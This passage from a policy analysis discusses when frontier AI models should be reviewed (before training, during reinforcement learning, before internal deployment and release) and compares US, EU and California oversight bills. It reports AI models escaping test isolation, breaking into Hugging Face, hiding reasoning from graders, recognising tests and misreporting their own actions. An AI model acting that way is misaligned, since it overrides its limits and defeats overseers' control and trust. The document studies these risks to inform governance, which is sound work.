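A supporter of the release gate could reply that most of these incidents were failures of containment. The agents were doing hacking exercises, and without an internet connection they could not have reached anyone. That is a good reason to isolate tests, but isolation has turned out to be hard. OpenAI strengthened its isolation after July, but on 20 September a model in training still got onto the internet through a misconfigured part of the network and queried a public chatbot. In October, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

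A check at release would still have been useful. OpenAI began releasing Astra seven weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, and an outside reviewer could have asked what the company had changed in the meantime. But a strict check at release, with no rules for earlier stages, gives a developer a reason to use its best model internally for longer, without outside checks.

### Earlier checkpoints

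A law could require a review before a large training run, during training or before internal deployment. The reviewer would have different evidence at each point.

**Before training**, there is no model to test, so a reviewer can approve only the company's precautions. The reviewer can examine the company's security, the isolation of its computers, its monitoring plans and the behaviour of its previous model. Some precautions have to start at this stage. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data only before the model learns from it. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists this removal among five current safeguards. Security against theft also has to be ready before there is anything worth stealing.

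It also matters which training the rule counts. Citing a Wall Street Journal report, thezvi writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September but hopes to create later models by putting the same base model through more reinforcement learning. A check that applied only before pre-training would miss those later runs.

The developer saves copies of the model during training, and testers can examine them. An early version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the leading companies' policies already provided for evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment. If testers examined a model every time its training compute doubled, a run that went from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP would need about seven rounds of tests. Testers could run automated tests that often, but not an eight-week laboratory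 trial with novices.

OpenAI wants more than tests at this stage. On 28 September, eight days after the escape through its network, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make one as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

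The guidelines are fairly concrete. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several of them:

- Developers should not reward a model for completing a task by cheating, because training strengthens whatever earns a reward.
- The software that grades the model's work should not see its chain of thought. Otherwise the model could learn to write reasoning that pleases the grader and hides what it is doing.
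- Developers should measure how often the model recognises tests, and set a level at which this blocks the run.
- A live monitor should look for harmful actions, alert a person on call and pause the run automatically before harm occurs.
- Records of what agents did should be tamper-proof, so that investigators can rely on them later.

These measures address the September incident much more directly than a test at release could. But they cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI excluded internal and external deployment from them. It is also unclear how a regulator would decide whether a safety case is good enough when the developer is still working out what one should contain.

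**Before internal deployment**, a reviewer can examine a trained model together with the permissions that staff want to give it. OpenAI's employees can let an internally deployed model use the internet, the messaging service Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome. A model with that access could leak secrets or change the software that trains its successor, even if no customer uses it.

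*AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025) recommended that companies extend their safety policies to internal deployment. Before staff could use a model, the company would test it for scheming, which means secretly working against its developer's intentions, and add controls. OpenAI now does something similar. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. In the research stage, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet know how the model will behave. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated environment. As a model gets more access, safety depends more on the model's own good behaviour.

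OpenAI's legal commitments were narrower as of May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, applies to models released externally, but it applies to internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. The November reviews go further, but OpenAI can change them when it likes.

Developers produce many versions of a model and would not want to file a report on each. A rule could instead require a review when a model above the capability line gets a new kind of access, such as the open internet, staff passwords or the power to change training code. This would also work for a model that keeps learning after release. The Centre for Future Generations gives such learning as a reason a single test before deployment can become irrelevant.

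None of these three checkpoints quite fits the Hugging Face or UK AISI incidents, because the agents were being tested at the time. Hazardous tests need their own safety rules, as laboratory work with dangerous viruses does. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations until it had tightened internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. By 1 October it had resumed most of its evaluations.

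| Checkpoint | What a reviewer can examine | Harm it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | Data, security, isolation and plans for monitoring | Theft, or escape through a known weakness |
| During training | Saved versions of the model and records of its actions | Training that rewards cheating |
| Before a hazardous test | The test's design, its connections and who is watching | Break-ins such as the one at Hugging Face |
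| Before internal deployment | The model and the access it would have | Damage by an agent that staff are using |
| Before release | The model, its safeguards and its record inside the company | Misuse by customers and the public |

Officials have started to accept that risk begins before release. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks are now emerging during development itself, though the institute wants to help write technical standards rather than impose them. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists weak controls on training and internal deployment among ten gaps in British safeguards. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants a regulator that could pause high-risk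 training and testing.

Such a power would take the strict tier well beyond what Altman described on the podcast. It would let officials inspect a company's research, where most of its trade secrets are. That is a serious objection for someone who dislikes regulation, but the power would affect only the few companies that train models above the line. Without it, the strict tier would not cover the period in which most of the known incidents happened.

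### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Altman promised to match it. An embedded evaluator could follow a training run day to day and see whether staff obey the company's safety rules, neither of which is possible for someone who only receives a finished model for 30 days.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will place a team of six in the company for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly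 to help OpenAI's own researchers.

The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes all four but denies that they have the access Altman promised. They can't read the company's Slack messages, they can talk only to certain people, and none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI also called the agreements a retreat. Their dispute with the company may lead them to judge it harshly, but OpenAI itself acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed.

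The publication rules also limit what outsiders will learn. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Transluce can't publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models the public knows least about.

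The programme is a voluntary pilot, so it depends on the goodwill of the company being examined. A law could make it a stronger check by giving evaluators access to whatever they need and requiring them to report serious problems to the government.

### What the companies' pauses show

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning for models close to deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic also stopped some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks that month.

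After the September escape, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October. (NDTV dates the escape to 2 September, but other reports give 20 September, which fits an 11-day pause ending on 1 October.) During the pause, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the models it had stopped training. Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and tended to push ahead without asking permission. The cancellation is a good example of a release check working, though the check was the company's own.

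On 30 November, Amodei said Anthropic was also delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The delay applies to pre-training, and Anthropic said no safety incident had prompted it, as InfoCom reports from TechCrunch. A company can therefore pause before training as well as after something has gone wrong. Amodei also published principles for legislation that include testing, audits, independent evaluators and ways to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*.

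These decisions show that stopping is technically possible, and OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can cut off further output from its research models within 35 seconds of an order, according to ITHome. But the decisions don't show that companies will stop when it is expensive. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year on Epoch's index, the frontier advances by only 0.4 points in eleven days and about 1.6 points in six weeks.

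OpenAI complains that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage when it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. The complaint is reasonable, and it supports a legal requirement, because a careful company loses less by waiting if every developer above the line must meet the same conditions.

### Why open-weight models need their own rule

Once an open-weight model is public, its developer cannot recall it or keep its safeguards in place. The House of Commons committee treats the lack of safeguards for irreversible release as a separate gap in the law, and notes that Chinese developers are producing more and more open-weight models.

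Epoch estimates that the best open-weight models lag the most capable models by about three to four months. At 14 points a year, four months is less than five points on Epoch's index. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up about a third of a four-month lead.

This limits what a test can achieve if the law requires it only of the first developer to reach a dangerous capability. Suppose the leading model is ready for release in month 0, and a rival will publish an open-weight model with the same capability in month 4. The test lasts one month, and the rival is exempt.

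| What happens to the leading model | When the public gets it | When the open-weight equivalent appears |
|---|---|---|
| It faces no test | Month 0 | Month 4 |
| It passes the test | Month 1 | Month 4 |
| It fails, and better safeguards take six more months | Month 7 | Month 4 |
| It fails, and the developer never releases it | Never | Month 4 |

Even if the leading developer never releases its model, the test keeps the capability from the public for only four months, a sixth of the first two years. If the model passes, the test delays it by one month and may leave it with better safeguards for the next three months, until the unprotected version arrives. In general, if the lag is L months and the delay is d months, the public waits L or d months, whichever is shorter.

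The calculation assumes that the rival works independently. If it trains its model on the leader's answers, a later release by the leader would delay the rival too, and the open-weight version might appear in month 5 instead of month 4. Epoch's figure is an average for general ability, and the lag for a particular skill, such as planning a biological attack, could be much longer or shorter.

Four months can still be useful, because the test finishes in month 1 and gives the government and other defenders three months' notice of what an open-weight model will soon be able to do. In cybersecurity, software companies could use that time to fix flaws that the leading model has found. The committee points out that finding flaws protects essential services only if their operators can identify the affected systems and install the fixes. In biology, three months is probably too short to develop and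 distribute a vaccine.

To provide more than a few months' protection, the law has to require testing for every developer whose models reach the dangerous level, including those that reach it late. This is another reason to use fixed thresholds for dangerous capabilities, since a threshold that rose with the best models could exempt later developers. An American law would still have little power over a foreign company that publishes its model's weights abroad, which makes the argument about competition with China relevant here.

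A rule for open weights could require a trial period as well as tests with the safeguards removed. A developer would first offer the model as a hosted service, watch how people use and misuse it for some months, and publish the weights only if no serious problems appeared. The trial would miss some risks, because people can retrain an open-weight model in ways that a host would never permit. It would also delay the researchers and small companies that depend on open models, which is easier to justify if the rule applies only to models above a dangerous-capability threshold.

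Officials would also have to decide what to do when an equally capable open-weight model is already available. Blocking the new model would prevent little additional harm, since a criminal could download the existing one. But if the law always allowed models no more dangerous than those already available, one careless developer anywhere in the world could set the standard for all the others. A compromise would be to let a new model match the existing ones but require a full safety case for any improvement in a dangerous skill.

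### The case for stopping development

Some people think no arrangement of tests is enough. Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban both the development and deployment of superintelligence, and Axios calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. How much the ban would cover depends on the definition of superintelligence, which is disputed. His bill with Casar would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements to prevent anyone from building superintelligence elsewhere, according to his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

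Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, relies on what developers themselves say. He told the Associated Press that companies are telling everyone there is "a good chance that human life ends" if they succeed in creating superintelligence, and he compared this to Russian roulette. Amodei said last year that there was a one-in-four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", which is higher than the one-in-six chance from a revolver with one bullet in six chambers. His phrase could include disasters short of extinction, so the two figures are not quite comparable, but no government would license a power station if its builder gave such odds.

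If the worst outcome is the end of human life, the acceptable risk is tiny, and tests can't show that a risk is that small. By the same formula, ruling out a failure rate above one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure, and even those would provide little evidence about a system more capable than the people testing it. Altman and Brockman accept part of this argument in their November proposal, which says that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand.

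Irreplaceable, a new group, wants to halt all frontier development. In early December it launched a campaign modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, with a budget of at least $1 million. Its executive director, Phil Aroneanu, says that a pause would give Congress time to write good legislation. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64 per cent of Americans thought that AI had been developing "too fast", but people who think so may only want development to slow down, not halt.

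The most practical objection to a ban on training is that it would be hard to enforce. Releases are public, but a company can train a model out of sight. Inspectors would need to watch large data centres and know what the computers there were doing. Efficiency gains would make this harder every year. Even at the slower rate discussed earlier, training a banned model would take only a hundredth of the original compute after a little over four years. Supporters of a ban can reply that very few companies can train frontier models today, and that those companies depend on large, visible facilities. This makes a halt of a year or two look much easier to enforce than a permanent ban. Without an international agreement, though, a national halt would, like a test imposed on one developer, delay a capability only until somebody it doesn't cover catches up.

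A halt would also sacrifice benefits. The committee cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to Britain's annual labour productivity growth over the next decade. But much of that gain would come from businesses adopting AI, and they could keep adopting existing models during a halt in frontier development. The losses would mainly be in work that current models can't do, perhaps including some medical research, and would grow the longer the halt lasted. A halt could also disrupt safety research, since OpenAI's September pause stopped evaluations along with training.

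Some supporters of testing would say that they are already proposing a conditional pause, because a developer that must show its model is safe before continuing has to stop whenever it can't. OpenAI's proposal for reinforcement learning runs works this way, and so does the temporary half of the Sanders–Casar bill, which would end once a regulator could review models. The permanent ban differs because no evidence would ever lift it. A test at release also differs, because the developer could keep training the model and using it internally after it failed.

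How much a conditional rule differs from a ban therefore depends on the standard developers must meet. A developer might be able to show that an agent stays within its authorised targets in nearly all realistic tasks, but nobody can currently show that people would keep control of a system far more capable than themselves. A law that required such proof before anyone trained such a system would halt the work until someone could provide it.

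## Who runs the tests and who can stop a release

A failed test protects nobody unless someone learns of the failure and can act on it. Public debate tends to reduce this to whether the government should approve AI models, but approval combines five powers. A law can give them to different bodies, or leave some of them with nobody:

1. To see the model and the developer's records.
2. To test the model.
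3. To judge whether the results are good enough.
4. To block a release, or reverse one.
5. To hear the developer's appeal.

UK AISI tests models and publishes many of its findings, but it cannot stop a company from releasing a model. A developer gives up far less by letting officials see its model than by needing their permission to sell it, so someone who distrusts regulators could accept a requirement to give officials access and still oppose giving them the power to block a release.

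### A release that Washington has already stopped

In June 2026 the US government took two AI models off the market without a law written for that purpose. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the Commerce Department issued an export control directive covering Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5. Export controls normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. This directive required Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.

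Anthropic objected that the government had found only a narrow potential jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). It said this did not justify recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt almost every new frontier release. Fable 5 returned about three weeks later. By then Anthropic had added filters against harmful hacking requests, and the government had let a limited group of American infrastructure organisations use Mythos 5 again, GovConWire reported. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The government had also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners.

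The government judged the models, blocked them and decided when the block would end. LawAI, which studies AI law, argues that the episode apparently caught officials by surprise, and that they used powers that were never designed for frontier AI and may not have been lawful here. It also argues that the company got no due process. Anthropic does want the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with clear rules and a technical basis.

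This episode suggests that passing no law may not prevent a government approval requirement. Officials who are frightened enough will look for an existing power to use. A statute that grants a power to block releases can also limit that power.

### How the orders, accords and bills divide the powers

Earlier in June, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It provides for up to 30 days of voluntary testing before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", who get early access partly to make critical infrastructure more secure. By its own terms, the order does not authorise any compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. It gave agencies 60 days to design the framework, and the administration has not published the result.

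A May draft of the order would have allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The eight-week laboratory trial with novices would fit into 90 days, but 14 days would allow little beyond automated tests. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nonetheless describes the order as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment.

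The White House accord of September gives the government a smaller role than the order does. The Associated Press reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the accord, which relies on auditors the companies choose.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in June about what should follow a bad test result. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, the same week Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). Altman told lawmakers that month that the Commerce Department should get more money for testing, but that its sign-off should not be compulsory. Anthropic wanted a power to block models, and has since given members of Congress a draft bill (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Under the bill, outside evaluators registered with Commerce would regularly review the largest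 developers and their models. Only Commerce could seek to stop a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C.

The most detailed bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It combines licensed private verifiers with emergency orders by the Secretary of Commerce. The bill is still in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). An older Senate bill, the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would set up a federal testing programme to give Congress evidence for later rules. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the programme requested, including code, training data and model weights, according to Legisletter.

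On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a SAFE AI Act. The act would include safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and a targeted emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, the Republican among them, wants developers to show "they've done their homework" before a model is widely used, and wants an outside body to check that work. The three have not yet released the bill's text.

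California may act sooner. Governor Newsom has signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. A day before the SAFE AI outline came out, his advisers recommended state safety standards, compulsory independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

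The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through outside experts. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

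| Design | Who sees the model | Who tests it | Who judges the result | Who can block or reverse a release | Who hears an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (in force) | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Federal agencies, with a classified benchmark | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Nobody | Nobody |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Internal and outside auditors | The same auditors | The company | The company | Nobody |
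| Altman's message to Congress | Commerce | Commerce | Commerce advises, the company decides | The company | Nobody |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | A federal programme | The same programme | The same programme | The law bars release by a developer that does not take part | Courts |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Licensed verifiers and Commerce | Licensed verifiers | Verifiers, then the Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary, in an emergency | Commerce, then federal courts |
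| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered evaluators | The developer and the evaluators | Evaluators, then Commerce | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Higher courts |
| SAFE AI Act (outline) | An outside checker | The developer, with an outside check | Not settled | The federal government, in an emergency | Not settled |
| California's recommendations | Independent testers | Independent testers | Testers, against state standards | The state, in an emergency | Not settled |
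| EU AI Act (in force) | The AI Office | The developer, and the AI Office if it chooses | The AI Office | The Commission | EU courts |

Almost every design lets some outsider see and test the model, but the designs differ a great deal on whether anyone can block its release. The AI Risk Evaluation Act sets fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that refuse to take part in testing. According to Legisletter, a developer that cooperated fully would comply even if the result was terrible. The American bills that include a power to stop a model mostly reserve it for emergencies.

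Senate negotiators were working on another bill in September. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected senators from both parties to introduce it within weeks. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. It gives a company a reason to take a bad test result seriously even if no official can block the release, because the result could be used against the company in court.

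### The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act requires verification only of "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. These developers must hire a licensed verifier and give it access to records, staff and systems. The verifier assesses the developer's safety framework, monitoring and safeguards, including for models that the developer uses only internally. It reports to the developer and the Commerce Department at least every six months.

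A model passes if its precautions are adequate, meaning that its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both. Suppose a verifier expects benefits worth $20 billion and estimates a 1 per cent chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 3 per cent, the expected loss is $30 billion and the model fails. No existing test can distinguish a 1 per cent chance of such a disaster from a 3 per cent one, so the result would depend heavily on the verifier's judgement. The formula also allows large profits for a developer's customers to outweigh a danger to people who never use the model.

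To issue an emergency order, the Secretary of Commerce must find an "imminent catastrophic risk". The harm in question is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps with a weapon, acts harmfully without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of such harm, and an imminent one as a risk that is "present or impending". A court would have to decide whether this lets the Secretary act as soon as the risk exists, which would cover many powerful models before release, or only when the disaster itself is close, which would cover hardly any.

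The Secretary can start with a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. Unless there is no time, the developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem. After the order, the developer has 10 days to request a hearing, where the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order, and Commerce has 30 days to decide. The Secretary can then issue a 90-day final order and renew it after a new finding. Violators face fines of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators face up to 10 years in prison. The order also covers altered versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs.

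The company has fairly strong protection once a final order exists, because it can challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington and then in the appeals court. Before that, courts can hear only constitutional challenges, so a company could lose 45 days of sales before a judge considers whether officials misread the evidence. That is a serious loss if the officials were wrong, though the period is limited and includes a hearing.

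The bill offers weaker protection against the opposite mistake, failing to issue an order when one is needed. If the Secretary ignores a verifier's warning, nobody has a right to a hearing. The Secretary appoints the Under Secretary for AI Security, who would run the licensing system, and can issue or withdraw an order without that official's agreement. Congress would receive every order and a report twice a year, but it could easily overlook a case where the Secretary declined to issue an order.

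The act would also be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Officials could not repeat June's improvised block by citing catastrophic risk. If they cited ordinary trade or security concerns instead, the company would have to prove that these were a pretext.

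Lau and colleagues report from Politico that Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would leave stricter state laws in place, require more incident reports, and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. She published a summary on 19 November but had not released the bill text a week later. Any bill not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, must be reintroduced.

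The usefulness of an emergency power depends partly on which incidents trigger it. Another emergency bill, Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents, which companies would have to report within 15 days. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside red-teaming and other structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, but it would apparently not cover that break-in, which began inside a test of an unreleased model.

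### One failed test under four designs

A hypothetical developer has $8 billion in revenue and has spent $15 billion on AI over the past three years. It has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 FLOP and will start selling access in 20 days. On day 0, a test shows that the model, with its safeguards on, can take over a well-defended company network without human help.

Under Executive Order 14409, federal testers know about a model only if its developer volunteered it. The NSA's director can designate it a covered frontier model, and the agencies can share their assessment with the developer. The agencies can also help choose trusted partners, who will use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before criminals can use it. The agencies may ask for a delay, but the developer can release the model on day 20. The public may never learn the result of the tests, because the benchmark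 is classified. To stop the release, officials would have to find another legal power, as the Commerce Department did in June.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer's verifier is the first to learn of a danger, and the next step depends on how urgent the verifier considers it. If the verifier sees an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, by day 3. If the Secretary then serves a provisional order on day 4, the developer has until day 14 to request a hearing, and Commerce must decide by day 44. The provisional order lapses on day 49, so a decision on day 44 leaves the Secretary five days to issue a final order. That order could run to about day 139 before renewal.

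If the verifier considers the failure serious but not imminent, the process is much slower. If an earlier report found the safeguards adequate, the verifier must correct it within seven days, and Commerce and the developer receive the correction at the same time. The developer then has seven days to propose fixes, and the verifier has another seven to say whether they are good enough. That takes them to day 21, but the model can go on sale on day 20. The developer must publish its own risk assessments by day 20 and may not knowingly misstate them. If the release broke the developer's published safety framework, the Attorney General could seek an injunction and fines of up to $1 million a day. These penalties would do little to deter a company with a vague framework, unless Commerce's regulations forced it to be more precise.

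Anthropic's draft bill also gives an evaluator 72 hours to report an imminent risk on the bill's list, which includes cyberattacks. Commerce would know by day 3 and would have 17 days to persuade a judge that the model poses a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A judge is a better safeguard against political misuse than a Secretary who decides alone. But the evidence would be hard to assemble, because one successful simulated attack does not show how much damage real attacks would do. Baker Botts notes that none of the recently disclosed incidents caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Even the Hugging Face break-in might not have met the bill's standard.

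The EU's rules would apply if the developer sold the model there. The developer would have had to notify the Commission that the model was above the compute line, evaluate the model and reduce any systemic risks. The AI Office could request the test results, run its own evaluation and, through the Commission, seek restrictions or a recall. But the developer does not need approval before putting the model on the market, and the Act sets no deadline for the office to act. If the office had not acted by day 20, the model could go on sale, and the office could still take these steps afterwards.

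Under all four designs, the failed test alone would not keep the model off the market on day 20. Someone has to take a further step, and under the American bills that person has to prove a danger of disaster. On a natural reading of his podcast remark, Altman was asking for more than this.

### Who has to prove what

A release gate shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who has to show that the model is safe enough. In *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, the Bureau of AI warns that emergency powers depend on somebody being able to recognise an approaching catastrophe. Current tests often can't show whether one is approaching. When the evidence is unclear, a release gate blocks the model and an emergency power doesn't, so the burden of proof may decide more cases than the wording of the safety standard.

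Someone who distrusts regulation has good reasons to prefer the emergency power. Safe models would reach customers without delay, officials would have to explain themselves, and a hostile administration could not punish a company by sitting on its application. But an emergency power works best when harm builds slowly enough for officials to notice. It works very badly for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them.

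Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei's outline of 30 November called for independent safety tests, government authority to block models that fail, and risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally. He also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to develop its successor. These proposals go well beyond his company's draft bill.

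Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, so far only a framework, would go further. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Any AI company worth at least $1 billion would need a charter from Congress, with reapproval every 10 years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Charters would also bring rules on ownership, unions and boards. This is close to the opposite of a two-tier policy, because it regulates whole companies, including many that pose no extreme risk.

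American merger law suggests a compromise. Companies planning a large merger have to notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days. They may then merge unless the government goes to court to stop them. An AI law could similarly require developers in the strict tier to submit their test results and safety case and wait 30 days. Officials could extend the wait once, with written reasons, if a test had failed or was unfinished. When the wait ended, they would have to clear the model or ask a judge to stop it. In the imagined case, the company could not start selling the model on day 20, but it would know the deadline for an answer. For open weights, the law could require explicit approval before release, because a mistake would be permanent.

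### Staff, computers, access and secrets

The number of models under test at any time depends on how many arrive and how long each test lasts:

models under test at once = models per year × length of a test in years

Epoch projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 200 by the start of 2030, which is about 57 new ones a year. If each test takes 30 days, testers will have an average of 57 × 30/365, or about 4.7, models to test at a time. Assuming each model requires 20 specialists, they need about 94 people. Tests of 90 days would raise that to about 280. A capability screen could remove many of these models early, but releases tend to cluster, so an agency that hired for the average would regularly miss its deadlines.

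The American testing body started much smaller than the British one. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI, which is a small office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. That is less than the $15 million estimated earlier for 30,000 long test runs of a single model. Britain had launched what became UK AISI in 2023 with £100 million, and by 2025 the institute said it had more than 100 technical staff. These early sums cover different periods and are a poor guide to spending in late 2026.

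Besides lacking money, CAISI has no statute to protect it, so an administration could close or redirect it. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June, would have written CAISI into law with a director appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, would charge large developers a registration fee. Congress could use a similar fee to pay for tests, so that taxpayers would not have to subsidise the industry's most valuable companies and no developer could choose how much to spend on its own tests.

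Testers need access to the model's chain of thought, a version of the model without its usual filters, the records of earlier tests, and enough time on the developer's computers. They can do most of this work on the developer's premises. Requiring companies to hand over weights and code, as the AI Risk Evaluation Act would, could put several companies' most valuable secrets in one federal building, an attractive target for foreign spies. Testing on site avoids that, but the company could then watch the testers and learn their test questions. A locked environment that neither side can inspect alone would help, though somebody would have to build it and check it for leaks to the internet, given what happened in UK AISI's own evaluations.

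Secrecy also needs limits. The FRONTIER Act exempts verifiers' reports from freedom-of-information requests, and companies can redact the public versions if they describe and justify what they remove. Commerce can read the full text. That is better than the executive order, under which outsiders can see neither the threshold nor the result. Employees are another source of information, since they may know about tests the company never disclosed. The June draft included whistleblower protections, as does Anthropic's draft, but the FRONTIER Act has no section on them.

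### Government testers or paid verifiers

Supporters of private verifiers argue that a government laboratory would be too slow to build, and keep rebuilding, a science that barely exists. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in favour of the Obernolte–Trahan approach, argues against having Congress simply fund CAISI to run the tests, because "the tests don't exist yet". Several verifiers with different methods might find problems that one agency would miss. They could also pay salaries closer to those of the AI companies.

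Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that every part of the verifier's plan is adequate to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. If nobody knows which tests are adequate, the Under Secretary cannot honestly make that finding. The government would need enough experts to judge the verifiers' methods, and those experts would make up much of the staff it needed to run the tests itself.

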